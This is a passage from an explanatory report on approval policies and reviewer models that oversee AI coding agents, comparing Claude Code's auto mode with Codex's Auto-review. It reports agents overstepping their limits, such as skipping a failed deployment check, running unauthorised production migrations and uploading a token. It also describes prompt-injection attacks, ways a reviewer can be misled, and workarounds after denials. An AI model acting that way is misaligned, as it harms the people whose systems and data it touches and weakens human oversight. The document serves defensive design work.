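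Anthropic reports that in this case and two others from inside the company, Claude then found a safer method or checked with the user. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### A starting classification

The table gives starting rules for four other kinds of infrastructure change.

| Change | Allow | Ask | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
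| Deployment | Releases to a test environment | Releases to production | Releases that skip a required check |
| Schema migration | Changes to a test database that a script can rebuild | Changes to a production database | Dropping a column that current code uses |
| Network or DNS | A new address for a test site | Changes to production addresses, routes or firewalls | Opening a customer database to the whole internet |
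| Build pipeline | Reading logs or repeating a failed test | Edits to the pipeline's files or credentials | Removing the pipeline's approval step |

A company that releases software twenty times a day may find the rule for production deployments too strict. It could approve in advance, as Stanford does with standard changes, releases that pass every test, go to a small share of customers first and don't change the database.

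### Deployments and the limits of rolling back code

A *deployment* puts a version of software into use. If version 42 of an online shop is faulty, the company can usually *roll back* by deploying version 41 again, which may take only a few minutes.

Rolling back a deployment restores the old code but doesn't correct data the new version has already written. Suppose version 42 calculates the wrong tax for three hours, during which 600 customers place orders. Rolling back to version 41 fixes the calculation for new orders, but the 600 existing orders still contain the wrong amounts, and some customers have already received invoices. Someone has to find and correct each order. The approver should therefore ask what the new version will write, send or charge before anybody notices a fault.

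By default, Claude Code's reviewer model blocks production deployments and direct pushes to a project's main branch. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped verification. Anthropic classes the retry as an action to block because it could affect shared infrastructure. The table lists it under "forbid" because an agent that has just failed a check is a poor judge of whether the check matters. If the check is broken, a person can fix it.

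Reviewing an agent's actions won't catch bad advice that a person follows. In March 2026, outages lasting almost six hours stopped customers from buying anything on Amazon's website and app, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. An internal document initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon attributed that one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that is correct, a person made the change, so an approval policy for agents wouldn't have applied and the ordinary review of production changes would have had to catch the mistake.

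### Schema migrations and dropped columns

A database's *schema* is its structure, including its tables and their columns. A *schema migration* changes that structure, often as part of a deployment. Rolling back the code afterward can be easy if the migration added something, but impossible if it removed something.

Suppose version 8 of the shop's software adds an optional "phone" column to the customer table. The release is faulty, so the company returns to version 7. The rollback works without any change to the database because version 7 ignores the new column. The company should leave the column in place, because removing it would delete the phone numbers that 300 customers may already have entered.

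Now suppose a later release, version 9, no longer uses the "fax" column, and its migration drops that column. If the company then returns to version 8, every customer page fails because the old software queries the missing column. Adding the column again stops the errors, but the new column is empty, and the 12,000 fax numbers can be restored only from a backup, if there is one.

| | Added optional column | Dropped column |
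|---|---|---|
| Does the previous version of the software still run? | Usually, because it ignores the column | No, if it uses the column |
| What does reversing the migration do? | Removes the column and anything saved in it since | Creates an empty column |
| When should someone approve it? | Before the release | Separately, after the release has proved stable |

Many database migration tools let a developer write a reverse step for each migration, but an agent shouldn't treat that step as proof that the change is reversible. The reverse step for dropping a column creates a column with the same name and type, but it doesn't restore the deleted data.

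A company can split the removal of a database column into stages that are each easy to understand. It first releases software that no longer uses the column, then waits, perhaps two weeks, until it is confident that it won't need the previous version. Finally, it saves the column's contents elsewhere and drops the column, which is the only step that destroys anything.

Adding a column can also break the software. If the new column is required and has no default value, version 7 can no longer save new customers because it leaves the column blank. Some changes also lock a large table while they run, so a migration that takes a second on a test database could stop sales for ten minutes in production. The approval prompt should include the number of rows, the expected duration and the result of testing the change with the previous version of the software.

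Anthropic's incident log records an agent attempting migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes this to an overeager model, as it does the uploaded GitHub token. The agent lacked authorisation to run the migrations, even if they would only have added columns. The simplest protection is to give the agent credentials only for a test database. It can write and test the migration there, and a person or an approved pipeline can run it in production.

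### Network and DNS changes

*DNS* is the system that translates a name, such as a website's address, into the number that computers use to find it. Other computers keep a copy of that number for a period that the name's owner sets. If that period is 24 hours and an agent enters the wrong number, some visitors' computers may keep using it until the next day, even if someone corrects it five minutes later.

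The owner can reduce this delay in advance by shortening the period to five minutes and waiting a day for the old copies to expire. After that, it can reverse a mistake in roughly five minutes. An agent could prepare this step and check that the wait is over. The policy can then require approval for the switch and show the old number in the prompt.

Grigorev's original plan for moving his other website was similarly cautious. He intended to move the existing site first, then its DNS, and try the new version under a separate address before switching the main one. The plan was sound, but the shared Terraform setup and missing state file caused trouble.

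Like access changes, network changes can lock administrators out. Suppose an agent tightens a firewall, which controls the connections a system accepts, and accidentally blocks the administrators' connection. The old rule is still on record, but nobody can reach the firewall to restore it. A timer can solve this by restoring the old rule after ten minutes unless an administrator connects and confirms the new one.

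As with temporary access grants, a timer that restores the old rule doesn't make it safe to open a connection, because an outsider can copy the data before the timer runs out. So a policy can be more lenient about timed changes that close a connection than about those that open one.

### Changes to build pipelines

A *build pipeline* is a series of automatic steps that turns code into working software, usually by testing and then deploying it. The pipeline often holds production credentials that the agent doesn't have, so an agent that can edit the pipeline may be able to use them indirectly, for example by adding a step that deletes a server.

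Some services run the edited pipeline as soon as somebody uploads a branch, before anyone has reviewed the change, so requiring approval before merging is too late. The service should run pipelines from unreviewed branches without production credentials, or only when a person starts them.

Small mistakes in a pipeline can affect everyone who uses the finished software. In 2025, somebody planted malicious instructions for an AI model in Amazon Q's extension for a code editor. According to TechTarget, AWS traced this to a GitHub token with the wrong permissions in the project's build settings. An approver who looked only at the software's own code would have missed the problem.

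Pipelines can also improve an approval policy. Grigorev mentions Atlantis, which lets a team require every production change in Terraform to go through its pipeline. The agent proposes a change, the pipeline produces a plan, a colleague approves it and the pipeline applies it, so the agent never needs production credentials. Grigorev decided this was excessive for him because he works alone and would only be approving his own changes.

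Approval has to come before the step that changes production. If a pipeline automatically applies whatever reaches the main branch, merging a change has the same effect as running `terraform apply`. A policy that forbids the agent from applying changes but lets it merge them without approval would then leave production unprotected.

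## Can an action be classified from the tool's label alone?

Many of the rules so far depend on facts that somebody has to check for each action, such as whether a tested backup exists or what a Terraform plan would destroy. Classifying each tool once would be much less work. A company could then let its agents call every tool labeled "safe" and require approval for the rest.

Many tools already come with labels of this kind. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The maker of a ticket tracker, for example, can write an MCP *server*, a program that offers tools such as "read ticket" and "close ticket". The program that runs the agent, called the *client*, gets a list of tools from the server and sends the model's calls to it. The client can hold a call until a person approves it.

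### The four hints

Each tool on the list has a name and a definition of its arguments. It can also have *annotations*, which include four true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour. The meanings and defaults in the table come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference for the standard's Python software. The last column lists uses suggested in the project's post about the hints, Model Context Protocol (2026).

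| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change its environment. | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them. | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. | False | Retry after a failure |
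| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does. | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. Repeating an idempotent call with the same arguments has no further effect, so the idempotent hint helps a client decide whether to retry a call, but not whether the agent should have made it.

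The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints. Model Context Protocol has scheduled the next version for 30 March 2027. One of its interest groups is assessing whether the four hints are adequate and has six proposals for changes to consider.

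### Hints from untrusted servers

Whoever writes a server also writes the annotations for its tools. Someone could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that skips approval for read-only tools would run it without asking. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

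When the project reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. The project settled on a compromise that lets each client decide how much weight to give the hints. But it acknowledges that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. Installation is weak evidence that a server can be trusted, because a developer may install one after reading only its description.

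A company could instead keep a list of servers whose hints it accepts, such as those its own staff wrote, and apply the defaults to all others. The defaults may produce extra approval prompts, but they don't make the policy less safe, because they are the most cautious values.

Even with trusted servers, a policy can't rely on a tool's name alone to identify it. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", so a rule that allows "search" could apply to the wrong one. Model Context Protocol suggests adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique, so the company should assign the identifiers itself. It should also check for new tools periodically, because a server's list of tools can change after installation.

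### Comparing the hints with a registry of 536 tools

Honest hints may still be too coarse. Waghmare and Sufi compared them with their own registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which gives each tool a class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). To make the comparison, they converted the hints into classes by applying the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the tool is read-only, it is R0.
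2. If it is open-world, it is R4.
3. If it isn't destructive, it is R1.
4. Otherwise, it is R3.

The conversion ignores the idempotent hint. It can never produce R2, the class for compensable actions, because none of the hints records whether someone could make up for an action's effect.

The two classes matched for 363 of the 481 tools whose comparable hints could be verified, and differed for the other 118 (24.5%). The hints gave the higher class for 85 of those 118 tools and the lower class for 33.

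Most of the matches are tools that only read:

| Class in the registry | Comparable tools | Hints give the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 (92%) |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 (74%) |

Outside R0, the hints match the registry for only 83 of 178 tools, or 47%. But many of the mismatches wouldn't change what an agent may do. For example, the hints put 32 of the R3 tools in R4, but an agent has to ask before using a tool in either class.

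If approval starts at R2, the choice between hints and registry changes the outcome for 61 tools. For 41 of them, only the hints would require approval, and those prompts would be unnecessary if the registry is right. The other 20, for which only the registry would require approval, are more worrying because they include 10 tools that the registry classes as irreversible despite their read-only hints.

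The registry may be wrong too, because its labels are only drafts. In the review of 150 tools, Sufi rated 148, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools and were higher for 67 and lower for 6.

The match rate of about half probably understates the registry's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included a large share of the rarer classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the rate to about 74%. But the R1 (restorable) labels were the least reliable. Of the 31 tools with that label, the review kept one in R1 and moved 30 to a higher class. The suggested policy lets agents use R1 tools without asking, so if a company adopted the draft labels, no approval step would catch these errors.

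Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who can restore the earlier state and whether an outsider might have seen the change. The 118 differences therefore measure how often two unverified sets of labels disagree, and they can't be used as an error rate for the hints.

### Arguments: one database tool, two queries

The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which accepts any command in the database language SQL. An online shop's agent could use it to count the orders from before 2020, and then to delete them.

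The count and the deletion have the same label because the label applies to the whole tool. An accurate label has to cover the worst the tool can do, so it would be "not read-only" and "destructive". A policy that uses only the label must either let the deletion run or hold every count for approval, perhaps forty times a day. The specification recommends showing people a tool's inputs before the client sends a call, which would at least let a careful approver tell a count from a deletion.

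A policy can classify each call separately by using its arguments. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, each tool starts with a class for its broadest effect. Rules can then lower the class for narrower uses, and a call with missing arguments normally keeps the original class. Waghmare and Sufi tested 58 of these rules, covering 40 tools, in 738 combinations of rule and test case, and the software chose the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the test shows that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

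A good rule for database queries is hard to write. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the first word of a query doesn't prove that it only reads, because the query's effect also depends on the functions it calls and on how the server behaves. They advise matching queries against a narrow form known to be safe instead of checking for dangerous words. More generally, text patterns miss commands that look different from the ones they list but have the same effect.

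Splitting the tool in two is often easier. The shop can offer one tool whose database account can only read orders and another whose account can change them. If the agent sends the deletion through the read-only tool, the database rejects it, however the agent words the query. The agent can therefore count orders without approval. The read-only account should exclude confidential tables, since reading those can also do harm.

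### Destination: one Git push, two repositories

Suppose an agent runs `git push origin main` in two projects. The command uploads new commits to a repository on a code server. One repository is private and can be opened by six colleagues, while the other is public. Both uploads accidentally include a file of customers' phone numbers.

If an agent pushes a file of numbers to a private project shared by six colleagues, they can delete the file and agree not to use the numbers. A push to a public repository is irreversible because outsiders may already have copied the numbers.

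An accurate label would be the same for both pushes. A tool that can't force-push only adds commits, has no further effect if the push is repeated, and communicates with an outside system. In the conversion that Waghmare and Sufi used, the open-world hint puts both pushes in R4, so the agent would also need approval for every push to the private repository. "Open-world" is also ambiguous. According to Model Context Protocol, "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local computer, depending on where the server runs.

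The arguments aren't enough to classify the action either. In a Git push, "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in the project's Git settings, and a setting on the code server determines whether the repository is public. The system enforcing the policy has to look up both just before the push, because a colleague may have made the repository public that morning.

The company could then let its agents push to their own branches in a list of private repositories, and require approval for any public push. This would be tedious for an open-source project that publishes code many times a day. Such a project could reasonably allow a public push once a colleague has reviewed the exact commits and a scan has found no passwords or personal data in them.

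### Environment: the same call in test and production

The two arguments of `execute_sql` also don't show whether the database holds invented test data or the shop's real orders. That may depend on the server's configuration, so the same deletion could be harmless on test data and disastrous on real orders. The tool's author can't put this in the label, because companies will connect the same tool to different databases.

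A company can add the missing information itself. With the software from Waghmare and Sufi, it could record that the deletion tool is R1 in its test environment because a script rebuilds the database every night. It should attach this exception to the database's address and account, not to the tool's name. Otherwise, if someone later connects the tool to the production database, the exception will still apply and the agent could delete real orders without approval.

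### Earlier actions in the same session

A tool that searches emails does little harm if the agent can't pass the results to anyone. It is more dangerous if the agent can also fetch web pages or run code. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders.

The danger comes from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. A model can't reliably distinguish these from its user's instructions, so one planted text may be enough to make an agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. According to Model Context Protocol, researchers demonstrated this by combining a malicious calendar event description with a server that reads calendars and a tool that runs code. People often combine tools from several servers in one session,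 so the developer of any one server can't label the risk of the combination.

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a rule that considers what the agent did earlier in the session. Once an agent has read data, the rule assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested the rule on 2,158 recorded runs, 1,046 from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kang and colleagues tested POLAR. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much older than current models.

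They replayed the records without rerunning the agent and counted an *approval point* wherever a rule would have required approval. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link its success to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions that would have needed approval, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
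| Ask for writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware rule | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware rule, with web reading as an ordinary read | 18 | 1,891 |

All 11 extra cases depend on how Waghmare and Sufi modelled web reading. Fetching a page can disclose data, even though it looks like a read, because whoever runs the website receives the requested address. If an agent fetches a page from an attacker's site and includes a customer's name in the address, the attacker learns the name. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such fetches as ordinary reads, the advantage disappeared, as the last row of the table shows. The result supports treating web requests as possible disclosures, but it doesn't show that session rules are better in general. All 11 cases also came from one part of AgentDojo, its tasks in the chat program Slack.

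Even with a score of 29 out of 29, the rule may not have stopped every attack. The score excludes the 18 successful attacks that the authors couldn't link to an action, and a person may approve a harmful call when asked.

Across all runs without an attack, there were 9 more approval points, an increase of about 0.5%. Most of these runs came from τ²-bench, where the two rules required approval equally often. In the 21 runs from Slack, approval points rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%, while in a set of office tasks they fell from 28 to 24. A company whose agents read both internal messages and the web would probably see an increase closer to the Slack figure. An approved list of destinations might reduce it, since the list in this test was empty.

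Both rules would interrupt people often. Of the 770 attack-free runs that the agent completed successfully, only 119 would have gone through without an approval prompt under the session-aware rule, and 118 under the read/write rule. Under either rule, about 85% would have stopped at least once for approval.

Better labels might help a little. Some proposals to the MCP project would mark tools that handle private data or return untrusted content, so that a client could detect when a session combines all three parts of the trifecta. The interest group is also considering whether servers should compute some annotations when a tool is called, in which case the label could, in principle, depend on the arguments.

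### Fixed rules and model judgement

The rules above are *fixed*, meaning that a program looks up facts and applies the same test every time. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi built works this way and doesn't use an AI model to make the decision. A company can test fixed rules before relying on them, and instructions hidden in a web page can't make the program grant an exception. But somebody has to anticipate each kind of action, and the rules can use only facts that the program can look up.

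Suppose an agent writes a 200-line script to reorganise a folder of customer files and asks to run it. A fixed rule can match the command that starts the script but can't easily determine what the script will do, so it has to allow all new scripts or hold them all for approval. A reviewer model can read the script, compare it with the user's request and detect, for example, that line 140 deletes a folder the user never mentioned.

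The reviewer model can also miss line 140, or reach a different decision about the same script tomorrow. If it reads a comment in the script that claims the user approved the deletion, it may believe the comment. Even without an attacker, misjudged consent explained most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic's reviewer model let through. (A later section covers how accurate such models are.)

AgentTrust, another system that Waghmare and Sufi discuss, uses rules to intercept actions and a model to judge ambiguous requests. This division seems sensible. Fixed rules should apply wherever a fact settles the question, and the model should judge only the remaining cases. The model also shouldn't be able to overrule a fixed rule that forbids an action or requires a person's approval, because a successful prompt injection could then remove that protection.

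| Action | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Counting orders through a read-only account | Fixed rule, from the account's permissions | Allow |
| Deleting orders in production | Fixed rule, from the database's address | Ask |
| Pushing to a public repository after reading customer records | Fixed rule, from the destination and the session's history | Ask |
| Running a new script in a test folder | Reviewer model, from the script and the user's request | Allow, or ask if the model is unsure |

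Such a policy can still use the hints. For example, the Model Context Protocol project describes a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. A wrong hint does less damage if the policy also checks other evidence. But if a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox, which work even if the hint is wrong.

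## How do Anthropic and OpenAI define the actions their coding agents may not take alone?

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine fixed rules with a reviewer model, but their reviewers check different actions. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, the reviewer model checks almost every action except reading files and editing files in the project. In Codex, it checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. If an agent tries to run a command that deletes a file from the project folder, Claude Code's reviewer model checks the command first, whereas Codex normally runs it without a check.

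Both companies revise their rules often. The Claude Code rules described here date from October and November 2026, and most of the Codex rules date from May and June 2026.

### The route an action takes in Claude Code

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed series of steps until one of them settles it, according to Anthropic:

1. If the action matches an allow, ask or deny rule that the user or the organisation has written, Claude Code applies the rule.
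2. If the action only reads, or edits a file in the working folder, Claude Code allows it.
3. Otherwise, the reviewer model allows or blocks it.

Some files, such as Git's own records, shell startup scripts, and Claude Code's settings, can affect much more than the project. An agent that could freely edit a startup script could add a command that runs later without review. Writes to these files therefore go to the reviewer model, even if an allow rule covers them.

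Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`, because a Python script can do almost anything the developer can. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that the developer didn't think of, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends every shell command to the reviewer model. With this setting on, commands take longer to start.

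If Claude Code recognises that a command would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, it asks for approval in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. It asks even in the mode that skips almost all other prompts, unless the user has separately turned this one off.

The reviewer model receives only part of what the agent sees. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it includes the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It leaves out tool results to protect against prompt injection. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer model to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

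The reviewer model loses useful evidence this way. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4417, the reviewer model can't check whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

An agent can also start a second agent, called a *subagent*, to do part of its task. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so a task that the first agent invented could look like one the user had authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and all of its work at the end. The last review can only add a warning to the subagent's report, because the actions have already happened.

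### The four groups of default blocks

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic sorted the default block rules into four groups. The current documentation has a single long list instead, but most of its entries still fit them:

| Group | What the agent would do | Examples from the current list |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Cause a permanent loss or send private data out | Force-pushing; deleting cloud storage in bulk; sending sensitive data to an outside address |
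| Degrade security | Make a system harder to monitor or defend | Removing a test that guards a login; opening a local service to the public internet |
| Cross trust boundaries | Rely on something that the agent has no reason to trust | Downloading code and running it at once; pointing a program at an unrelated company's server |
| Bypass review or affect others | Avoid a safeguard, or change what other people use | Merging code that no person has approved; stopping other users' jobs on a shared cluster |

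The reviewer model is supposed to judge a command by what it does, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, the model should treat them as one action.

A comment on a code server can also change production. Some teams let people apply a Terraform plan by posting "atlantis apply" under a proposed change, so the reviewer model blocks the agent from posting that comment.

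The reviewer model blocks some commands because it can't determine what they would affect. For example, `rm -rf "$OLD"` deletes whatever folder the name "OLD" stands for, and the model blocks it if nothing in the conversation shows which folder that is. The agent can try again with the folder's full path so that the model can check what would be deleted. Similarly, in shared temporary folders, the agent may delete a file by name but not every file older than a week, since some of those may belong to other programs.

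### Which rule wins

The reviewer model's rules have an order of precedence, which Anthropic divides into four tiers:

| Tier | Name in the settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional block | `hard_deny` | Blocks the action whatever the user has said |
| Block that intent can clear | `soft_deny` | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit intent covers it |
| Exception | `allow` | Lifts a matching `soft_deny` block |
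| Explicit intent | None, since it comes from the conversation | Lifts any `soft_deny` block that remains |

The only unconditional built-in rule is the one against sending private data out. User intent can override the blocks on force-pushing, production deployments and bypassing auto mode itself. An organisation might prefer to make the last of these unconditional.

An organisation can add its own rules, but it has to choose the right tier. If a company adds a `soft_deny` rule against changing the settings of its orders database, developers can't delete the rule, but any of them can override it by adding a personal exception for that database.

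If the company never wants an agent to make the change, it can use `hard_deny`. For commands the company can describe exactly, a deny rule in its managed settings is stronger, because Claude Code enforces it before the reviewer model is involved.

### "Clean up the repo" and "force-push this branch"

According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

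An agent told to "clean up the repo" could delete unused files, fix the formatting or sort the folders, none of which would replace anything on the server. If it also decides to tidy the branch's history by rewriting and force-pushing it, the agent has made a choice that the user may not have considered. "Force-push this branch" leaves much less to infer, because it names both the dangerous operation and its target.

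To lift a block, Anthropic requires the user's message to name both the operation and whatever makes it dangerous. If a user writes "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the block stays in place. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

The dangerous part of some actions is easy to miss. Suppose a developer says, "Commit the pipeline change and push it," and the change would make the build pipeline send a password to a new outside service on its next run. The reviewer model should still block the commit and the push, because the developer named them but not their effect. To clear the block, the developer would have to say that the pipeline may send that password to that service.

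An approval normally covers one action. To force-push again an hour later, the agent needs new permission, unless the user made clear that the approval was standing. Restrictions last longer than approvals, so if a user writes "don't push", the reviewer model blocks even pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user withdraws the restriction. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't decide for itself that the review has happened.

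A restriction stated in conversation can still disappear. In a long session, Claude Code shortens the earlier conversation to save space, and if this removes the message "don't push", the reviewer model can no longer apply the restriction. A deny rule is safer for important restrictions because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

### Trusted destinations, sensitive targets and protected infrastructure

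Claude Code's default rules don't specify which servers belong to the organisation, so it initially trusts only the working folder and the project's remote Git repositories that were configured when the session began. It doesn't trust any server address the agent adds later. It may therefore block the agent from sending data to a team's own storage until someone lists that storage in the settings.

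The entries are ordinary sentences, which Anthropic advises writing as if for a new engineer. A company might write, "The storage bucket named build-logs holds our test results, and every developer may write to it." Three settings matter most here:

| Setting | Default | What an entry does |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted destinations | The working folder and the project's existing server copies | Lets the agent send data to the named place |
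| Sensitive remote targets | Any machine or environment with "prod" or "production" in its name | Requires explicit approval before the agent opens a remote shell there |
| Protected infrastructure | A broad guess from names and context | Requires the user to name the change before the agent applies or destroys anything there |

Trusting a destination only allows the agent to send data there. If the build-logs bucket is on the trusted list, the agent can add a test result, but the entry doesn't let it empty the bucket. This is useful because an organisation may want to let many agents write to the same place but have a person approve every mass deletion.

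The other two settings can weaken protection if somebody fills them in carelessly. Suppose a company has two live servers, "billing-prod" and "shop-live". The default covers billing-prod because of its name, but misses shop-live, so an administrator lists shop-live as a sensitive target. Named targets replace the default, so the rule now covers shop-live but no longer covers billing-prod unless the administrator lists it too.

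If an organisation writes its own `soft_deny` list and leaves out `"$defaults"`, its list replaces the built-in one. A company that wanted to add one rule about its payroll system could accidentally remove the blocks on force-pushes and production deployments. Claude Code's `claude auto-mode config` command prints the rules in use, and an administrator should run it after every change.

The reviewer model may also lack information that the agent has. It normally assumes that a repository is private unless the name or address suggests otherwise. If the agent checks and finds that the repository is public, the reviewer doesn't receive that result, because Claude Code's own review requests leave out tool results. To correct the assumption, the user can mention in the conversation that the repository is public, or an administrator can record it in the settings.

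The reviewer model ignores allow rules in a project's own settings but reads CLAUDE.md, even though anyone who can edit the project can usually change that file too. An instruction there such as "never force-push" is helpful, but an organisation should review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to its settings.

### The sandbox boundary in Codex

What Codex may do alone depends mainly on what its sandbox allows. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles. One lets commands only read, another also lets them write in the project and in temporary folders, and the last removes the restrictions.

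For a project under version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting the agent write in the project but not access the network. On the user's computer, the operating system enforces these sandbox limits. Git's records and Codex's settings stay read-only even inside the project, so an ordinary commit, which writes to Git's records, presumably has to run outside the sandbox.

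When the agent needs to act outside its sandbox, it asks for approval. The request normally goes to the user, but with *Auto-review* switched on it goes to a reviewer model. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its page on permissions, states that this changes only who answers the request and leaves the sandbox's limits as they were.

OpenAI says auto-review handles the agent's requests to run a command with extra permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the project, visit a new website or call an MCP tool that needs approval. Codex always requires approval for a tool whose hints mark it as destructive, even if another hint marks it as read-only.

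Few actions reach review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer model.

This makes the position of the boundary very important. Suppose a company turns on network access for Codex and allows its hosting provider's address so that the agent can check whether a server is running. The network rule checks the destination of a request, not its content. If the agent has a credential that can delete servers, a deletion request to the same address also stays within the boundary and never reaches the reviewer model. To prevent this, the company would need to give the agent a read-only credential.

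OpenAI lets its own agents connect to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a sensible way to control where data goes, but the agents' credentials at approved destinations still need limits.

### How Auto-review weighs risk against authorisation

Auto-review is meant to block four kinds of action:

- sending private data or credentials to an untrusted destination
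- searching for credentials, such as passwords or the cookies that keep someone signed in
- weakening security broadly or for a long time
- destroying something when there is a significant risk of permanent damage

The reviewer model also assigns a level of risk to the action and judges how far the user has authorised it. OpenAI summarises the outcomes:

| Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the policy allows it. |
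| High | The action can run only if the user has authorised it sufficiently and no deny rule matches. |
| Critical | Auto-review denies it. |

OpenAI publishes the full policy in Codex's public code repository. An organisation can replace the part about its own systems and risks, but Codex keeps the general instructions to the reviewer model. A short example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* has two rules, one that treats uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high-risk and one that denies any action that would expose credentials or private source code to an untrusted destination.

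Suppose a developer at a company with those rules asks Codex to upload a harmless test report to a file-sharing service that the company hasn't approved. The upload is high-risk, but the reviewer model can allow it because the developer named both the file and the service. If the developer asks Codex to upload the company's private source code to the same service, the request is just as explicit, but the deny rule blocks it.

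In Claude Code, a similar rule would go in `hard_deny` if no user should be able to override it. Both systems therefore let people authorise some dangerous actions but not others. Codex makes the level of risk an explicit part of the decision, which should help an organisation understand why the reviewer model treated two requests differently.

The reviewer models also use different evidence. Codex's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can occasionally look something up. In the "cancel my job" case, this evidence could show that job 4417 belongs to a colleague. But it could also include an attacker's instructions in a tool result, or a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent.

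Anthropic tried giving its reviewer model this extra material and got worse results on its test of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. These results don't show which design is better, because the two companies used different models and tests.

Using a separate model to review actions makes sense in either design. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat a request for permission as an obstacle. The reviewer model only has to decide whether an action should run.

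### What happens after a denial

In both products, the agent normally keeps working after a first denial. Claude Code gives the agent a reason, usually the name of the rule that matched, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Codex returns the reviewer model's explanation and tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. If there is no clearly safer option, the agent should stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer model denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

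If the reviewer model blocks an agent from deleting a shared folder, moving the agent's own files out could be a safer alternative. Writing a script that deletes the same folder would be a workaround, because the effect is identical.

Repeated denials trigger a stronger response:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in the session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
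| Response | Pauses auto mode and shows approval prompts again | Ends the agent's turn |

A *turn* is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. The limits have different effects in long sessions. If the reviewer model wrongly blocked one harmless action in every 50, Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 after 1,000 reviews. Codex would never reach its limit, because there would be only one denial in any 50 reviews.

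Claude Code can't fall back on asking for approval when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit. Anthropic says the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run. This way, a few mistaken blocks don't waste hours of work. It also gives a persistent agent more chances to find an action that the reviewer model wrongly allows, so an organisation that runs agents overnight may want to stop them itself after repeated blocks.

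A user who disagrees with a denial can override it in some cases. In Claude Code, the user can select the action from a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry it, or state the approval in a new message. If the rule can't be overridden by approval in auto mode, the user has to leave that mode and answer an ordinary approval prompt. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which receives the approval but can deny the action again.

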